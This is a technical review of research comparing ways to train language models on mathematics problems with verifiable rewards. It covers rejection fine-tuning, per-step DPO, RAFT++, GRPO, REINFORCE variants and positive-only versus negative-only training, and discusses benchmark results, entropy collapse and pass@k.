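Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems similar to those in GSM8K and MATH, each with a solution, and fine-tuned baseline models on these solutions. For rejection fine-tuning (RFT), they sampled 100 solutions per problem from a fine-tuned 7B model, kept up to four different correct ones, and fine-tuned the original model on those. RFT matched a baseline trained on twice as many problems. Even with one solution per problem, the 7B model's own solutions worked better as training data than those of GPT-4 and Gemini. The researchers think this is because a model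 memorises less when the text is close to what it would write itself.

They increased the number of correct self-generated solutions from 10,000 to 50,000 while keeping the number of problems fixed at 8,000 or 16,000. Accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell. They blame spurious steps, which are wrong or irrelevant but don't change the final answer. In one example, Betty wants a wallet that costs $100. She has half the money, and her relatives give her another $45. The model writes that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, then ignores this and computes 100/2 = 50 and 50 − 45 = 5, which is the right answer. The verifier accepts the solution, and RFT then trains the model on all of it, including the useless step.

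To test this explanation, they inserted steps that usually lead to wrong answers into solutions that still reached the correct answer. RFT on these solutions produced a model worse than the baseline.

#### Penalising whole solutions and parts of solutions

To learn from failures, they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred ($a^+$) and one rejected ($a^-$). Its standard loss is

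$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model (here the baseline), and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to that reference. Minimising the loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

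The usual approach of pairing a complete correct solution with a complete wrong one gave no improvement over the baseline here, and tuning $\beta$ could not fully prevent a decline. Training on such pairs treats every step of a solution alike, as does training with a reward of +1 or −1 for the whole answer.

The alternative, per-step DPO, tries to find where each wrong solution went wrong. It cuts the solution after every step, samples continuations from there, and estimates the chance that the best of five is correct. Suppose this chance is 90% after each of the first two steps and 10% after each of the next two. The third step is the first to reach the lowest chance, so training rejects the text up to and including that step and ignores the rest. Setlur and colleagues did this for eight wrong solutions per problem.

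Per-step DPO beat the baseline and RFT at every data size on both GSM8K and MATH, and it also raised pass@5. Applying it to the model that had learned the inserted spurious steps raised accuracy by more than 6%. Both forms of DPO penalise failures, but only the per-step form helped, so a penalty alone was not enough.

Correct solutions can also contain steps worth penalising. The Betty solution, for example, has a correct final answer but includes a useless step. In a fuller version of the method, Setlur and colleagues cut correct solutions at steps with a low chance of success and added those fragments to the rejected texts. This lowered the error on MATH at every data size.

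#### What "eight-fold" measures

"Eight-Fold" in the paper's title means that per-step DPO on a given number of synthetic problems reached about the same accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning on eight times as many. It doesn't mean eight times the accuracy or an eighth of the compute. RFT, which trains only on successes, already doubled data efficiency, so the gain over RFT was about four-fold.

The gain in accuracy is smaller than these factors suggest, because adding problems improved ordinary fine-tuning only slowly. In the curves fitted by Setlur and colleagues, the error rate falls roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. Eight times as many problems would therefore cut errors by 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, where an error rate of 50% would fall to about 45%. The four-fold gain over RFT would correspond to 19% and 7% fewer errors, respectively.

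The method also needs a lot of extra sampling. If wrong solutions average five steps and each step gets five continuations, eight wrong solutions require 200 extra samples per problem. This is reasonable when new problems are scarce, but less attractive when sampling takes up most of the compute.

#### Information or penalty

Setlur and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of per-step DPO has the same best solution as imitation in which each step's log-probability is multiplied by $\exp(A/\beta)$. Here $A$ is the step's advantage, meaning the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it. If a step lowers this chance from 80% to 30%, its advantage is −0.5. With $\beta$ = 0.5 it gets a weight of 0.37, while a step that raises the chance by the same amount gets 2.72. Because the weights are never negative, on this account failures help by showing which steps to imitate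 more, and in principle a model could learn the same thing without any penalty.

The theorem requires both texts in a pair to share the same beginning, so that the shared steps cancel out of the loss. In most of the experiments, the preferred text was a separate complete solution, so part of the penalty still fell on the correct steps before the mistake. The method used in practice therefore only approximated the one in the proof.

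The method can fail if its estimates of success are wrong. If most continuations repeat a spurious step and still get the right answer, that step appears useful and training reinforces it. Results also depend on the starting model. Setlur and colleagues used an artificial task in which a model must find a path through a star-shaped graph, where the hard part is choosing the first node after the centre. Per-step training sharply reduced the test error when it started from a checkpoint after 60 or 200 rounds of fine-tuning, but after 580 rounds it did no better than further fine-tuning. By then the model had memorised the training graphs and seldom failed on them, so its samples no longer showed which choice was difficult.

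### What changed together

A simpler way to give failures a negative weight is to subtract the group's average reward from each reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) used this rule on samples from the previous version of the model. In the earlier group of eight samples with two correct, each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. ReST gives failures no weight, so switching from ReST to this rule adds a penalty, but it also changes how much each prompt counts. A correct answer gets a weight of 0.875 if it is the only one in a group of eight, but only 0.125 if seven of the eight are correct, whereas ReST gives every answer it keeps the same weight. Any difference in results between the two methods could come from the penalty or from the extra emphasis on hard prompts.

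The earlier studies have similar problems:

| Change of method | Fresher samples | Adds a penalty | Finer credit within an answer | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RFT to online RFT | Yes | No | No | None |
| Online RFT to GRPO | No | Yes | No | Reward model, KL penalty |
| Expert iteration to PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the learned baseline | Samples per question, restarts, KL penalty |
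| RFT to per-step DPO | No | Yes | Yes | Loss, extra sampling |
| Standard DPO to per-step DPO | No | No, both have one | Yes | Extra sampling |

Comparing offline with online RFT isolates the effect of fresh samples, and comparing standard with per-step DPO comes close to isolating the effect of finer credit assignment. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of penalising failed samples.

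*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) describes a more direct test, which runs GRPO as usual but sets every negative advantage to zero. This keeps the samples and the reward the same but makes the update smaller. The average update for a prompt grows with the sum of the weights on successes and failures, so removing the penalties leaves about three quarters of it at a success rate of 25% (1.73 out of 2.31) and only a quarter at 75%. The version without penalties therefore learns more slowly, especially on prompts the model mostly gets right. Chaudhry's 2026 counting experiment tried to separate the effect of penalties from that of fresh samples.

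## Training on successes nearly matches GRPO: the April 2025 mathematics experiments

The 2024 comparisons changed several things at once. In April 2025, Xiong and colleagues compared training only on successes with REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO, using the same problems and starting models. Training only on successes performed nearly as well as GRPO. Their follow-up tests suggest that much of the harm from penalties comes from prompts on which every sample failed.

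### Models, problems and tests

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct, a smaller general model already trained to follow instructions. The training problems came from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems with known answers, ranging from Chinese school exercises to international olympiads. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts and sampled four answers to each. The reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

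Xiong and colleagues tested the models on MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. They left out AIME 2024, a popular competition test, because it has only 30 problems and gave very noisy results for every method. The models answered every test problem 16 times, and the score is the average accuracy of those answers. Answers were limited to 4,096 tokens in training and testing, so the experiments cover fairly short reasoning.

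### How RAFT++ works

Plain RAFT makes several updates on each batch but ignores that the samples are slightly out of date after the first one. RAFT++ corrects for this with the importance ratio and clipping that PPO and GRPO use:

1. The current model answers each prompt four times, and the program records the probability of every token.
2. The program drops the failed answers.
3. Before each update, it computes the importance ratio $s_t$ of every remaining token.
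4. It raises the probability of the token with a weight equal to the ratio, or leaves the token alone if the ratio is above the clipping limit.

For a correct answer, the clipped objective of each token reduces to $\min(s_t,\,1+\varepsilon)$. The lower limit has no effect because RAFT++ has no penalties. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.20 when the model wrote it would get these weights:

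| Current probability | Ratio | Plain RAFT | Ratio without clipping | RAFT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.22 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Xiong and colleagues also tried the ratio without clipping on Qwen, and it did worse than plain RAFT. The last row shows a likely reason. Without clipping, a token that has already become much more probable gets even more weight, whereas its weight in plain RAFT never changes. Xiong and colleagues suggest that clipping may seldom apply, but that when it does, the ratio is far from 1 and an unclipped update can destabilise training.

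Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, removed both the ratio and the clipping from GRPO. The resulting method averaged 0.1 to 1.0 points higher than GRPO on English mathematics tests. The two findings are compatible, because without the ratio there are no growing weights for clipping to limit.

### The scores

These are the accuracies in the April version of the paper, in per cent:

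| Method | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, Minerva Math | Qwen, OlympiadBench | Qwen, average | LLaMA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 14.0 |
| RAFT | 77.4 | 34.4 | 37.8 | 49.9 | 26.3 |
| RAFT++ | 80.5 | 35.8 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| REINFORCE | 80.6 | 36.1 | 42.1 | 52.9 | 23.4 |
| PPO | 79.6 | 34.8 | 41.1 | 51.8 | 27.0 |
| GRPO | 81.6 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 53.9 | 29.4 |

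RAFT++ achieved 95% of GRPO's improvement on Qwen and 88% on LLaMA without using any failed samples. On Qwen, turning RAFT into RAFT++ by adding the importance-sampling ratio and clipping gained 2.6 points, more than the 1.4 points gained by switching from RAFT++ to GRPO. Iterative DPO, which does learn from failed samples, averaged only 48.2% on Qwen, though it ran on different software.

The June 2025 revision has different averages. On Qwen, RAFT scores 52.3%, RAFT++ 56.1%, REINFORCE 53.9%, GRPO 56.3% and PPO 52.5%. On LLaMA, RAFT++ scores 27.6%, REINFORCE 24.2% and GRPO 28.4%. RAFT++ is therefore only 0.2 points behind GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 points behind on LLaMA. REINFORCE, which was slightly ahead of RAFT++ on Qwen in the earlier version, is now 2.2 points behind it. The RAFT++ score on Qwen rose by 3.6 points between versions, which is more than the gap between RAFT++ and GRPO in either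 version, so small differences between the leading methods mean little.

On LLaMA, GRPO came first in both versions, followed by RAFT++, with REINFORCE well behind. GRPO and REINFORCE both penalise failures, but only GRPO did better than RAFT++, which trains only on successes.

### A fast start, then a slowdown

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed at about iteration 100 and GRPO later overtook it. On both models, RAFT++'s entropy also fell much faster than GRPO's, and the slowdown came once that entropy had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped producing enough different lines of reasoning to learn from, and that failed samples help GRPO avoid this.

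The curves alone don't show that the missing penalties caused the fall in entropy. RAFT++ also trains on prompts where all four answers are correct, which GRPO does not. Such groups become common as the model improves. At a success rate of 80%, they make up 41% of all groups of four. Imitating these answers can make the model's output less varied without making it more accurate.

A later experiment removes most of this doubt. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models only on tokens with zero or positive advantages and found that this caused the most severe entropy collapse of the methods it compared. Training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages kept entropy high. These runs used GRPO's advantages, which are zero when every sample in a group is correct, so all-correct groups cannot explain the collapse.

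Xiong and colleagues measured only average accuracy, which low entropy does not necessarily reduce. They did not report pass@k, and Zhu and colleagues later found that positive-only training lowered pass@k at large $k$.

#### Keeping variety without penalties

If low entropy caused the slowdown, another way of keeping entropy up should also help. Xiong and colleagues tested this with asymmetric clipping, or "clip higher", a technique from the GRPO variant DAPO. It keeps the lower limit on the ratio at 0.8 but raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28.

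The upper bound mostly limits unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability cannot exceed 1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that ratio at 0.012. Raising the bound therefore gives unlikely tokens more room to grow without affecting tokens that are already very likely.

On LLaMA, asymmetric clipping kept the entropy of RAFT++ steadier and raised its training reward in the later stages. Asymmetric clipping can therefore help keep a model exploring without training on failed samples. The published curves show RAFT++ with and without this change on the training problems, so it is unclear whether the improved version would have matched GRPO on the tests. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training tricks, also found that a higher upper clipping limit encourages useful exploration in aligned models.

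Another remedy is to train on fewer successes. *GRPODropout* (2026) removes some correct answers to which the model already assigns high probability, then adjusts the remaining advantages. The method reduced the entropy collapse and beat ordinary GRPO across three model sizes, but it did not beat the strongest alternative at every size.

### Which failures do the damage

To find out why GRPO did so much better than REINFORCE on LLaMA, Xiong and colleagues tested six versions of REINFORCE. The table shows the weight that each version gives to a sample, and how the training reward changed:

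| Version | One of four correct: the success / each failure | All four wrong | All four correct | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | +1 / −1 | −1 | +1 | Starting point |
| Subtract the prompt's mean reward | +1.5 / −0.5 | 0 | 0 | No improvement |
| Remove all-correct prompts | +1 / −1 | −1 | Removed | Little improvement |
| Remove all-wrong prompts | +1 / −1 | Removed | +1 | Large improvement |
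| Remove both | +1 / −1 | Removed | Removed | Slightly better, with steadier entropy |
| Remove both, divide by the standard deviation | +1.15 / −1.15 | Removed | Removed | Little further improvement |

Removing prompts with no correct sample made by far the largest difference. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO does well mainly because it does not train on them.

The second version is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Subtracting the mean also gives every sample of an all-wrong prompt a weight of zero, yet the reward did not improve, and the model drifted further from its starting point. However, this version also changes the weights on mixed prompts, giving a rare success a larger reward and the failures beside it smaller penalties. Removing prompts can also change how many samples the program averages over, and so the size of each update. Ignoring all-wrong prompts may well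 be necessary for GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE, but this test suggests it isn't sufficient.

The small effect of dividing by the standard deviation may be specific to groups of four. With rewards of +1 and −1, a group of four with both correct and wrong answers has a standard deviation of either 0.87 or 1, so dividing by it changes the weights by at most 15%. With one success among 64 samples, the standard deviation is 0.25, and dividing by it would quadruple the weights. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, with rewards of 1 and 0, a GRPO step on one prompt equals the standard deviation times the contrast between the prompt's correct and wrong answers. Without the division, the contrast would be multiplied by the square of the standard deviation, so very hard and very easy prompts would have less influence.

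#### Why penalties alone are so noisy

If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, all $n$ samples fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. With a 10% success rate and four samples, this is 66%. A failed sample has a $0.9^3$, or 73%, chance of being in an all-wrong group, since the other three samples must also fail. On hard prompts, REINFORCE therefore applies most of its penalties in groups with no correct samples.

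On fresh samples these penalties still point in a useful direction on average. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average update per sample is $2\nabla p$. The part that comes from all-wrong groups is

$$(1-p)^{n-1}\,\nabla p,$$

which is 36% of the total in this example. Removing these groups discards more than a third of the average update for such a prompt, and LLaMA nevertheless learned better without them.

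Noise is the most likely reason, because a hard problem allows many different mistakes, as in the earlier example with seven wrong answers. If the model can never solve the prompt, $\nabla p$ is zero, so the penalties cancel on average and each update is pure noise. Those updates still change parameters that the model uses for other prompts. Xiong and colleagues similarly argue that incorrect samples have high variance and produce misleading gradients, which can dominate the updates.

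This would also explain why the harm depended on the model. In the April scores, REINFORCE trailed GRPO by 6.0 points on LLaMA but only 1.0 on Qwen. LLaMA was the weaker model and probably produced more groups in which every answer was wrong.

### Reinforce-Rej

Xiong and colleagues named the version that removes both kinds of uniform prompt Reinforce-Rej. In the June version of the paper, it averaged 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on LLaMA, 0.1 points above GRPO in each case. It also drifted less from the starting model.

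Reinforce-Rej still applies the full penalty of −1 to every failure on a mixed prompt. On LLaMA, it scored 0.9 points more than RAFT++, while plain REINFORCE scored 3.4 points less. Penalising failures thus seems to help a little when the same prompt also has a success, and to hurt when it has none. The evidence that it helps is much weaker, because 0.9 points is a small gap and RAFT++ also differs from Reinforce-Rej in training on all-correct prompts.

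The kind of wrong answer may also matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. It trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning and uses those solutions as training material.

#### Recovering the hard prompts

Removing all-wrong prompts discards the problems that the model most needs to learn, and many of them are solvable. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Qwen mathematics model that answered 26.5% of a set of problems correctly with one attempt. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 81.3% of them at least once. When all four or eight samples for a prompt are wrong, more sampling would often produce a correct one.

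Reinforce-Ada therefore spends more samples on hard prompts. One version keeps sampling until it finds a set number of correct answers, then trains on a smaller selection of the samples. The extra sampling supplies correct answers for prompts that would otherwise have only failures. The paper reports that training converged up to twice as fast as GRPO with the same total sampling budget.

According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), DAPO samples replacements for uniform groups, while RL-ZVP gives their tokens non-zero weights based on entropy. In *Distill Where You Fail* (2026), a teacher model scores the student's tokens. On all-wrong prompts, those scores mostly pushed the student away from its own answers without guiding it to a correct one, so the method also trains the student to imitate the teacher's correct solutions.

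### Where filtered training fell further behind

Carrino and colleagues reached a less favourable verdict on filtered training. They trained three small models on 1,800 school-level problems from GSM8K, with eight answers per prompt and a limit of 512 tokens. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. One of their methods was GRPO with every negative advantage set to zero. The average scores on five English mathematics tests, in per cent, were:

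| Model | GRPO | GRPO without negative advantages | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 25.6 | 17.0 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 37.3 | 35.7 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 20.1 | 19.8 | 19.0 |

The gaps are small on the two larger models, much as in the 2025 experiments. The 0.5B model collapsed under both methods that don't penalise failed samples. Within 20 steps it was giving extremely short answers, and after RAFT it scored far below its pre-training-run score of 19.8%. Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential.

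The reward function may have contributed to the collapse. An answer earned 1 point for being correct and 0.1 for following the required format, and RAFT kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. When all eight answers were wrong, RAFT could still train on one of them. GRPO without negative advantages could also reward a well-formatted wrong answer in that case, and it never penalised similar answers on prompts where another sample was correct. A weak model often gets all eight answers wrong, so this problem would affect the 0.5B model most.

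The gap was also wider for agents that operate a web browser. In *AsyncWebRL*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots and then clicks or types. The two versions completed 39.3% and 40.5% of the test tasks when trained with RAFT++, and 45.4% and 44.4% when trained with the paper's modified GRPO. The researchers argue that successes are rare on harder tasks, and that imitating a slowly changing set of them cannot suppress the most common ways of failing.

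Penalties probably account for only part of that lead. Bai and colleagues trained while new samples were still coming in, so some samples were slightly out of date. An older system that also trained only on successes, but waited for each round of sampling to finish, scored 42.9% with the first version of the model. That is 3.6 points higher than RAFT++, which trailed the modified GRPO by 6.1 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

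## Training on failures alone: the June 2025 experiments

Xiong and colleagues had shown how well a model can do when training drops its failed samples. In June 2025, Zhu and colleagues also tried negative-only training, which drops the correct samples and only penalises wrong answers. With one attempt per MATH problem, the resulting model scored within a point of PPO and GRPO. With 256 attempts, it solved as many problems as it had before training, while models trained with PPO, GRPO or positive-only training solved fewer than before.

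### What differed between the runs

The first two models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Xiong and colleagues had also used, and Qwen3-4B, a newer general model with 4 billion parameters. The training set had 7,500 MATH problems. With 1,024 problems per round, the model returned to each problem after seven or eight rounds, so it could memorise solutions. Zhu and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens for the mathematics model and 32,768 for Qwen3-4B. To estimate pass@k, they drew 256 or 64 answers to each test problem.

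Both single-sided rules kept the importance ratio and a clipping limit of 0.2, which makes the positive-only version nearly identical to RAFT++. The researchers had to switch off their training software's default advantage normalisation because it would have cancelled every update.

The comparison between positive-only and negative-only training is better controlled than that of either with PPO or GRPO. Zhu and colleagues used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 in the PPO and GRPO runs but left it out of the other two because those did better without it. PPO and GRPO might have done better without it too. Every run had the small entropy bonus.

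Negative-only training also used fewer samples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 63.2% of MATH test questions correctly before training. If the training problems were about as hard as the test questions, the first round of 8,192 samples contained roughly 5,200 successes and 3,000 failures, and the number of failures fell as the model improved.

### From one attempt to 256

These are the MATH scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent:

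| Method | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 96.3 |

With a single attempt, the four trained models scored within 2.5 points of each other, but the gaps widened with more attempts. The positive-only model fell behind the untrained model at four attempts, GRPO at 16 and PPO at 32. The negative-only model stayed ahead of the untrained model up to 64 attempts and then matched it. The untrained model failed all 256 attempts on 3.1% of the problems, compared with 8.8% for the positive-only model.

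A model gains less from a second attempt when it consistently solves or consistently fails each problem. If it solves a problem with probability $p$, its pass@2 exceeds its pass@1 by $p(1-p)$, which is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and largest when $p$ is one half. Averaged over MATH, the gain was 12.8 points before training, 6.7 after negative-only training and 4.2 after positive-only training. Both rules made the model more consistent, but positive-only training had the larger effect and left more problems that the model almost always or almost never solves.

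A model's solutions can become less varied without lowering its pass@k. If the model can solve a problem by two methods and training removes one, it can still solve that problem by the other. The loss matters on a different problem, where only the lost method would have worked. This may be how positive-only training on one set of problems reduced the number of test problems that the model could solve. Pass@k cannot confirm this, because it measures only whether any answer was correct, not how many different correct solutions there were.

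### The two small tests

Zhu and colleagues also used AIME 2025 and AMC23, two sets of American competition problems. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and AMC23 has 40. Because they drew exactly 256 answers per problem for this model, pass@256 is simply the share of problems solved at least once, and the percentages convert to whole problems:

| Method | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 | AIME problems solved | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
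|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.1 | 46.7 | 14 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Positive-only | 11.6 | 43.3 | 13 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 10.0 | 53.3 | 16 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 10.3 | 50.0 | 15 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 8.5 | 43.3 | 13 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

The model trained only on failures solved one more AIME problem than the GRPO model and two more than the untrained model. Gaps this small can easily arise by chance. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has only a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a given 256 attempts, so sampling again from the same models could change their order.

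AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are another difficulty at large $k$. Random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 256 tries on 23% of problems. Language models don't guess evenly over that range, but a model with more varied wrong answers has more chances of a lucky hit. Pass@256 may therefore favour a high-entropy model even on problems it cannot reason through.

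Positive-only training had the best pass@1 on both small tests, but its 1.6-point lead over negative-only training on AIME is only about half a problem. MATH is a better guide because it is much larger, and there the positive-only model scored lowest of the four at every number of attempts, including one.

### Entropy and overfitting

During training, the positive-only model's entropy on the test problems dropped sharply, while the negative-only model's stayed close to its starting level. On the training problems, Zhu and colleagues found that positive-only training raised accuracy fastest and produced the most prompts with all eight samples correct. Negative-only training raised accuracy more slowly and produced the fewest such prompts.

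Positive-only training therefore did best on its training problems but had the lowest MATH test accuracy of the four, which Zhu and colleagues call overfitting. It is the only one that keeps updating on problems the model has mastered, and these updates accumulate over several passes through 7,500 problems. A much larger training set might narrow the gap, since each mastered problem would appear less often. However, Xiong and colleagues drew on a far larger collection and still saw entropy fall quickly under RAFT++, so repetition is unlikely to be the only cause.

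### Qwen3-4B and its unused ability

The gap between negative-only and positive-only training was largest on Qwen3-4B. In thinking mode, this model writes a long chain of reasoning before its solution. In non-thinking mode, the prompt already contains an empty reasoning section, so the model goes straight to the solution. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in non-thinking mode, where its pass@1 on MATH started at about 80%. Negative-only training raised this to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% that the untrained model scored in thinking mode. Positive-only training did not bring out this ability.

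The model already scores 94.5% when a prompt lets it think, so the 94.0% result looks much more like recovery of an existing skill than learning. One plausible explanation is that short solutions fail on the harder problems, so penalising failures shifts some probability to the longer, self-correcting style the model uses in thinking mode. The limit of 32,768 tokens left plenty of room for longer answers. If the gain did come from them, the trained model would also have lost the speed that non-thinking mode is meant to provide.

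Why positive-only training failed here is less obvious, because on fresh samples it has the same average update for each prompt as negative-only training. Noise may explain it. When a model solves a problem 80% of the time, positive-only training updates on four samples out of five, mostly making whatever the model happened to write more likely. Negative-only training updates on one in five. If right and wrong answers move the parameters about equally, the squared update size, averaged over all samples, is four times as large under positive-only training, for the same useful movement. Here, positive-only training mostly reinforces the short style in which the model already succeeds.

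The effect reverses on hard problems. At a success rate of 10%, the squared size is nine times as large under negative-only training. So negative-only training should look best on models that already solve most of their training problems, such as a recent Qwen model trained on MATH.

### Keeping coverage and extending it

Negative-only training left pass@256 on MATH, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts, unchanged at 96.9%. The model may still have gained some problems and lost as many others. On AMC23 the untrained model already solved every problem, so no method could improve on it. Only the AIME results suggest that training extended the range of problems the model can solve, and that evidence consists of two problems. Zhu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training refines existing knowledge and does not introduce entirely new behaviours.

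Even a solid rise in pass@256 would not show whether the model had learned to solve new problems or only solved some more reliably. If training raises the chance of solving a problem on each attempt from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts rises from 23% to 92%. The problem will usually change from unsolved to solved, even though the model could already solve it occasionally before training.

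Researchers disagree about whether RLVR ever goes further than this. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, set out the two sides. Some studies found that trained models do worse than their starting models at large $k$, and others found that longer training eventually produces new kinds of solution. Yao and colleagues argue that both can be right, at different stages of training. Their formula for the average change in the logit of a token $v$ simplifies to

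$$\Delta z_v\;\propto\;\pi_v\,\big(A_v-\bar A\big),$$

where $A_v$ is the token's advantage and $\bar A$ is the average advantage over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A token gains if it is better than average, but a rare token gains very slowly because of the factor $\pi_v$.

Suppose a model can open a solution in several ways. Opening X has a probability of 90% and leads to the right answer 60% of the time. Opening Y has a probability of 1% and always leads to the right answer. The other openings have a combined probability of 9% and never lead to it. The average success rate is therefore 55%. In this first stage, the logit of X rises by 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and that of Y by 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045, before multiplying by the learning rate. Although Y is the better opening, its probability falls because the logit of X rises ten times as fast.

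The second stage begins when the useless openings have almost disappeared. Once their combined probability is less than two thirds of Y's, X is worse than average, so its logit falls while Y's continues to rise. Training that reaches this stage can recover the better method, but stopping in the first stage leaves a narrower model. With few samples, training may never reach the second stage. At a probability of 1%, Y appears in only 8% of groups of eight samples, and if X's gains reduce that probability further, the model may stop sampling Y entirely.

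Yao and colleagues take this as a reason to train for longer and to update only on samples that did worse than their group. The formula supports longer training better than it supports dropping successes. Rewards and penalties agree on average, so any advantage of penalties must come from their behaviour with few samples. The second stage also needs options that differ in quality. A verifier gives two correct complete answers the same reward, so neither can displace the other by being better.

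### Weighted-REINFORCE

Since positive-only training damaged pass@k and negative-only training was slightly less accurate with one attempt than PPO or GRPO, Zhu and colleagues combined the two with unequal weights. Their method, Weighted-REINFORCE, tries to increase

$$\lambda\sum_{\text{correct}}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\;-\;\sum_{\text{wrong}}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x),$$

with $\lambda$ = 0.1. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary REINFORCE, and setting it to 0 gives negative-only training. The scores on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, were:

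| Test | Negative-only, pass@1 | Weighted, pass@1 | Negative-only, pass@256 | Weighted, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 75.7 | 76.6 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC23 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |

The small reward for successes raised the score by about a point with one attempt and lowered it by 0.2 points with 256 attempts on MATH. On each of the other two tests, the difference with 256 attempts was one problem. Weighted-REINFORCE matched or beat both PPO and GRPO at every number of attempts on all three tests, although it is simpler than either.

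Weighting successes by 0.1 is equivalent to choosing a high baseline. With rewards of 1 and 0, subtracting 0.91 and multiplying by 1.1 gives about +0.1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Ordinary REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 corresponds to a baseline of 0.5. Chung and colleagues had found that high baselines made their simple policies slower to commit to one option, and the results of Zhu and colleagues fit that pattern. GRPO uses the prompt's success rate as its baseline, so it weights failures ten times as heavily as successes only on prompts that the model solves about 91% of the time. On harder prompts it gives successes much more weight.

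The published comparison on this model does not include ordinary REINFORCE ($\lambda$ = 1), so it is hard to tell how much of the lead over GRPO comes from the smaller weight on successes. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, ignores prompts whose samples all succeed or all fail and, in these runs, had a KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues used $\lambda$ = 0.1 throughout, so the experiments do not show how sensitive the results are to that value.

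### Longer training and weaker models

Zhu and colleagues saw a decline after hundreds of negative-only updates, but not with Weighted-REINFORCE. If each update uses 256 prompts, 200 updates take the model through the 7,500 problems about seven times. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding some positive reinforcement for long runs, or using negative-only training as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

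The scores from these experiments point to a possible reason for the decline. The gap between pass@8 and 100% is the expected share of prompts on which all eight samples fail. On MATH, negative-only training reduced this share from 11.6% to 9.9%, while the share of wrong answers fell much faster, from 36.8% to 24.3%. Groups without any success therefore accounted for about 41% of all failures after training, up from about 32%. As training continues, a larger share of the penalties falls on problems that the model can't solve, where they are mostly noise. These figures come from test problems, and the share could change differently on problems the model has trained on.

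The evidence also comes mainly from Qwen models, which Zhu and colleagues chose for their strong reasoning. They recommend Weighted-REINFORCE as an alternative to more complex methods when the starting model is already strong. This makes sense because penalising a failed answer shifts probability to the model's other likely answers, so the method relies on those being good.

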